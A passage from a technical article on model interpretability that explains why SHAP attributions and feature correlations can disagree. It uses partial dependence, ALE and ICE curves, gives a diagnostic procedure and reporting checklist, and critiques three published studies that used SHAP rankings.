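With interventional values, an input that the model ignores contributes nothing, so the largest terms identify the inputs that produce the gap. The covariance between the predictions and a numerical sensitive feature splits in the same way. In the four-feature example, $X_4$ has a covariance of 1 with the predictions, and all of it comes through $X_1$. The calculation doesn't show whether the model has a legitimate reason to use that input. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a problem either, because contributions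 of opposite sign can cancel.

### Three curves for one feature

When a correlation and an attribution conflict, the most informative step is to plot three curves for the feature:

$$M_j(z) = E[f(X) \mid X_j = z] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{PD}_j(z) = E[f(z, X_{-j})]$$

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z) = \int_{z_0}^{z} E\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(u, X_{-j}) \,\Big|\, X_j = u\right] du \;-\; C$$

$M_j$ is the average prediction among cases where feature $j$ has the value $z$, which an analyst can read from a scatter plot of predictions against the feature. Partial dependence, $\mathrm{PD}_j$, sets the feature to $z$ in every case and averages the predictions. $M_j$ and $\mathrm{PD}_j$ are the conditional and interventional value functions, respectively, with only feature $j$ known. Accumulated local effects (ALE) average the model's slope in the feature over the cases that actually have each value,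 then add up these averages from the lowest value up to $z$. The constant $C$ centres the curve on zero.

Marginal correlation depends on the model only through $M_j$. In a linear model, the partial dependence and ALE curves both have slope $w_j$, while the best straight line through $M_j$ has slope

$$w_j + \sum_{k \ne j} \frac{\Sigma_{jk}}{\sigma_j^2}\, w_k$$

The slopes therefore differ by the shared term from the covariance identity, divided by the feature's variance. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) calls this difference omitted-variable bias, though it is a bias only if the reader wants the feature's own effect.

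*DALE* (2022) works through an example in which $X_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $X_2$ always equals $X_1$. The ALE curve falls by 0.5 as $X_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. One model with this curve is $f = \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Its three curves change as follows.

| Curve for $X_1$ | Change from 0 to 0.5 | Change from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | −1 | 0 |
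| Partial dependence | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| ALE | −0.5 | 0 |

The average prediction falls twice as far as the ALE curve because $X_2$ rises with $X_1$. Partial dependence keeps falling after 0.5 because it includes pairs such as (0.7, 0.1), which never occur. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) accordingly recommends partial dependence only for independent inputs.

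To estimate ALE, software usually divides the feature's range into intervals and computes, for each case, the difference between the predictions at the two ends of its interval. Wide intervals reintroduce unrealistic inputs, and narrow ones contain few cases. *RHALE* (2023) notes that DALE avoids the unrealistic inputs by using the model's derivatives at the observed cases. This works for neural networks but not for decision trees, whose outputs change in steps.

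ALE leaves some ambiguity. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make the same predictions on all real inputs, but the ALE curve for $X_1$ has slope 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) advises plotting strongly correlated features together, because a change in only one of them is hard to interpret.

### A procedure for a disagreement

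The analyst should first make sure that the two rankings are comparable. For two attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey propose confirming that both explain the same output and define the features in the same way, comparing their value functions and reference data, and measuring the sampling error. For a correlation and an attribution, the analyst should correlate the features with the predictions instead of the outcomes, use the same cases for both measures, and rank the features by the standard deviation of their attributions. The analyst should also check the output scale, because SHAP values for a classifier may be in log odds while the correlations use probabilities. If the conflict remains, the analyst can locate its cause in five steps.

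1. Inspect the correlations among the inputs. Also try to predict the feature from all the others, because the product of two features may correlate with neither of them. If the feature is independent of the rest, the cause must lie in the shape of its effect or in an interaction.
2. Plot the predictions against the feature, beside its partial dependence and ALE curves.
3. Test for interactions and U-shapes. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots draw one curve per case, showing how its prediction changes with the feature. If the curves aren't parallel, the feature interacts with something. For a suspected pair, switch both features and compute $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is zero without an interaction. In the delivery example it is 38 − 24 − 26 + 20 = 8.
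4. Retrain the model with new seeds and recompute both rankings.
5. Change the feature in real cases, staying within the range found among similar cases, and rerun the model. Then change the features that normally accompany it as well.

| Finding | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|
| Average prediction slopes; partial dependence and ALE are flat | Unused proxy |
| Average prediction is flat; partial dependence and ALE slope | Suppressor |
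| Average prediction slopes one way, partial dependence and ALE the other | Sign reversal |
| Partial dependence and ALE are U-shaped | Opposite effects within one feature |
| All three are flat, but ICE curves slope in different directions | Interaction |
| Attributions change between seeds; correlations and accuracy don't | Features that can replace one another |
| Large attribution, but realistic changes barely move the output | Off-manifold inputs |

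Partial dependence and ALE can also disagree. They have the same shape whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, so a difference in shape always involves an interaction, possibly one that appears only at off-manifold inputs. When several mechanisms operate at once, the analyst may need to repeat the steps for the features that accompany the one in question.

### The procedure applied to the suppressor

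In the four-feature example, $X_2$ ranks last by correlation and second by attribution. It correlates with only one other input, $X_1$, at 0.89. The average prediction is the same at every value of $X_2$, but the partial dependence and ALE curves both fall by 1 for each unit increase in $X_2$, which is the pattern of a suppressor. The ICE curves are parallel straight lines, which rules out interactions and U-shapes.

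Retraining could still show that the model's use of $X_2$ was an accident. Suppose a new linear model gives $X_2$ a weight that differs by $\delta$ from the original. The other weights can offset this change only as far as the other features predict $X_2$, so the new model's excess error is at least

$$\delta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(X_2 \mid X_1, X_3, X_4) = 0.19\,\delta^2$$

If the excess error is at most 0.01, $|\delta|$ is at most 0.23 and the weight of $X_2$ lies between −1.23 and −0.77, so every linear model that accurate relies heavily on $X_2$. The bound vanishes only in the noise-free version of the example, where a model that ignores $X_2$ is equally good.

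Among cases with the same values of the other three features, $X_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.44, so raising it by 0.4 produces a realistic row. The prediction then falls by 0.4, about a third of the predictions' standard deviation. If the disturbance rises by 0.4, $X_1$ and $X_2$ rise together and the prediction doesn't change. The developer should keep $X_2$, but a scientist looking for the signal has no reason to study it.

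### Importance without direction

Readers may also expect a feature with a high attribution to have a clear direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, tested how often important features lack one. They built a response from features with known roles, including two with linear effects, one with a symmetric curved effect, an interacting pair and a noise feature. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, then fitted a linear regression of the response on the top-ranked ones. They counted a feature as having a clear direction if the confidence interval for its coefficient excluded zero.

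Over 100 repetitions, the rank correlation between SHAP importance and coefficient size averaged 0.46, and about 56% of the selected features had no clear direction. The regression always recovered the signs of the two features with linear effects. The 56% depends on how many directionless features the experiment included, so it doesn't estimate the share in ordinary data.

The results for random forests trained on real data varied widely. In a power-plant dataset, every selected feature had a clear direction, and the linear regression explained 98% of the variation in the forest's output. In a bike-sharing dataset, 36% of the selected features had no clear direction, and the regression explained only 40%. Kim and colleagues therefore propose publishing the coefficients, their uncertainty and the quality of the linear fit alongside the SHAP ranking.

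The regression table wouldn't replace a marginal correlation, because the regression holds the other selected features fixed. In the four-feature example, it would give $X_2$ a clear negative coefficient without showing that $X_2$ is uncorrelated with the target.

### Three published rankings

In *Predicting Low Birth Weight in Big Cities in the United States*, Treister-Goltzman (2025) used 33 characteristics of 35 cities to predict the share of babies born underweight. Treister-Goltzman acknowledges that many characteristics may be highly correlated, but argues that the assessment of importance was "invulnerable to possible multicollinearity" because SHAP averages over all orders in which features can join the model.

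Averaging over feature orders can't change which correlated inputs the model learned to use, because it only divides the output of that one fitted model. The study's four best models explained between 79% and 82% of the variance in test data. Poverty, racial segregation and prenatal care were among the leading features in three of them, but the other model used only four features and none of these. All three would therefore have an interventional Shapley value of zero in that model.

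Treister-Goltzman then proposes interventions, including screening for chlamydia, whose infection rate was influential in all four models. Earlier research cited in the paper links the infection to low birth weight, so screening may well help. The SHAP ranking adds little evidence that it would, because a city's infection rate may be a proxy for poverty or access to care.

Pereira, da Luz and colleagues (2026) make a different mistake in *Chalcogen Impurity Barriers in 2D Systems via Semi-Empirical/Machine Learning Modeling*. They calculated the energy an atom needs to move across the surfaces of thousands of very thin materials, and trained a boosted-tree model to predict this barrier. For sulfur atoms, they compared the SHAP ranking of the top seven features with each feature's Pearson correlation with the barrier.

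| Feature, in SHAP order | Size of correlation with the barrier |
|---|---|
| Average valence number | 0.52 |
| Average electronegativity | 0.26 |
| Average atomic number | 0.48 |
| Band gap | 0.36 |
| Spread of a measure of singly coordinated atoms | 0.37 |
| Heat of formation | 0.30 |
| Mean of the same measure | 0.38 |

The rank correlation between the two rankings is only 0.21. Electronegativity comes second by SHAP and last by correlation. Pereira and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming of correlation and call SHAP "a much more sophisticated and complete nonlinear interpretability scheme". They add that earlier researchers also considered electronegativity the more important feature.

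The paper's description of its SHAP plot suggests a more specific explanation. High electronegativity raises the predicted barrier in some materials and lowers it in others. Opposite effects cancel in a correlation, so both numbers could be right. Correlated inputs may contribute too, because every pair among the top five features has a correlation of at least 0.23 in magnitude. The model's errors may also contribute, because the correlations use the calculated barriers instead of the predictions. ICE and ALE plots for electronegativity, and its correlation with the predictions, would help separate these explanations.

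The two measures can also agree when the inputs are strongly correlated. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and SHAP for Morphological Feature Identification of Longjing Tea Straightness*, trained three kinds of model to judge whether a tea leaf is straight, using measurements from 723 photographs. They computed Cliff's delta for each measurement, which is the probability that a randomly chosen curved leaf has a higher value than a straight one, minus the probability of the reverse. They averaged SHAP values over ten random seeds. The same three measurements ranked highest on Cliff's delta and on SHAP in all three models, and only the order of second and third place varied between models.

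The two measures agree here because both usually rank a feature first when it alone does nearly as well as the whole model. The leading feature is the length of the leaf's central line divided by the distance between its ends, which is almost a definition of straightness. Its Cliff's delta of 0.93 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965, while the full models average 0.978.

The leading measurement correlates at 0.83 and 0.77 with two others, and Fan and colleagues state that the division of credit among the three "is not unique". This remains true even if the ranking agrees with a one-feature test, because a proxy the model doesn't use can also show a strong association.

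### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions. It covers the model and the output, the definition of the features, the reference data, the value function, the sampling method and random seeds, and the known failures of the method. For tabular data, they recommend using interventional values for tree models by default and discussing conditional values where features are structurally related. This default suits questions about the model's output, but a study of what predicts a disease needs one of the other measures.

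A report that compares attributions with correlations should also state:

- the question, and whether it concerns one model, a training procedure or the real relationship
- whether the correlations use the predictions or the outcomes
- how the analyst summarised the attributions, and whether the signs survive in the summary
- the correlations among the inputs, and any features removed before training
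- how far both rankings changed between retrained models
- what happened when the analyst changed the feature in realistic inputs

Readers may take a feature's removal as a sign that it is unimportant. In *Development of an Interpretable QSAR Model for Predicting Coagulation Factor XIIa Inhibitors*, Kaya and Emre (2026) predicted how strongly chemical compounds block a blood-clotting protein. They dropped 680 chemical descriptors when filtering for correlations above 0.95. A dropped descriptor may be as closely related to the compounds' activity as the one that stayed. The remaining descriptors could still have correlations of up to 0.95, and Kaya and Emre warn that related descriptors may share attribution. They describe the top-ranked descriptors as "model-influential features rather than causal determinants", which stays within what SHAP can support.

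For the suppressor in the four-feature example, a full statement could read: "$X_2$ is uncorrelated with the predictions, but its interventional attributions have the second-largest spread, 2.00. The model subtracts $X_2$ from $X_1$ to remove a disturbance they share. Raising $X_2$ by 0.4 with the other inputs fixed lowers the prediction by 0.4."
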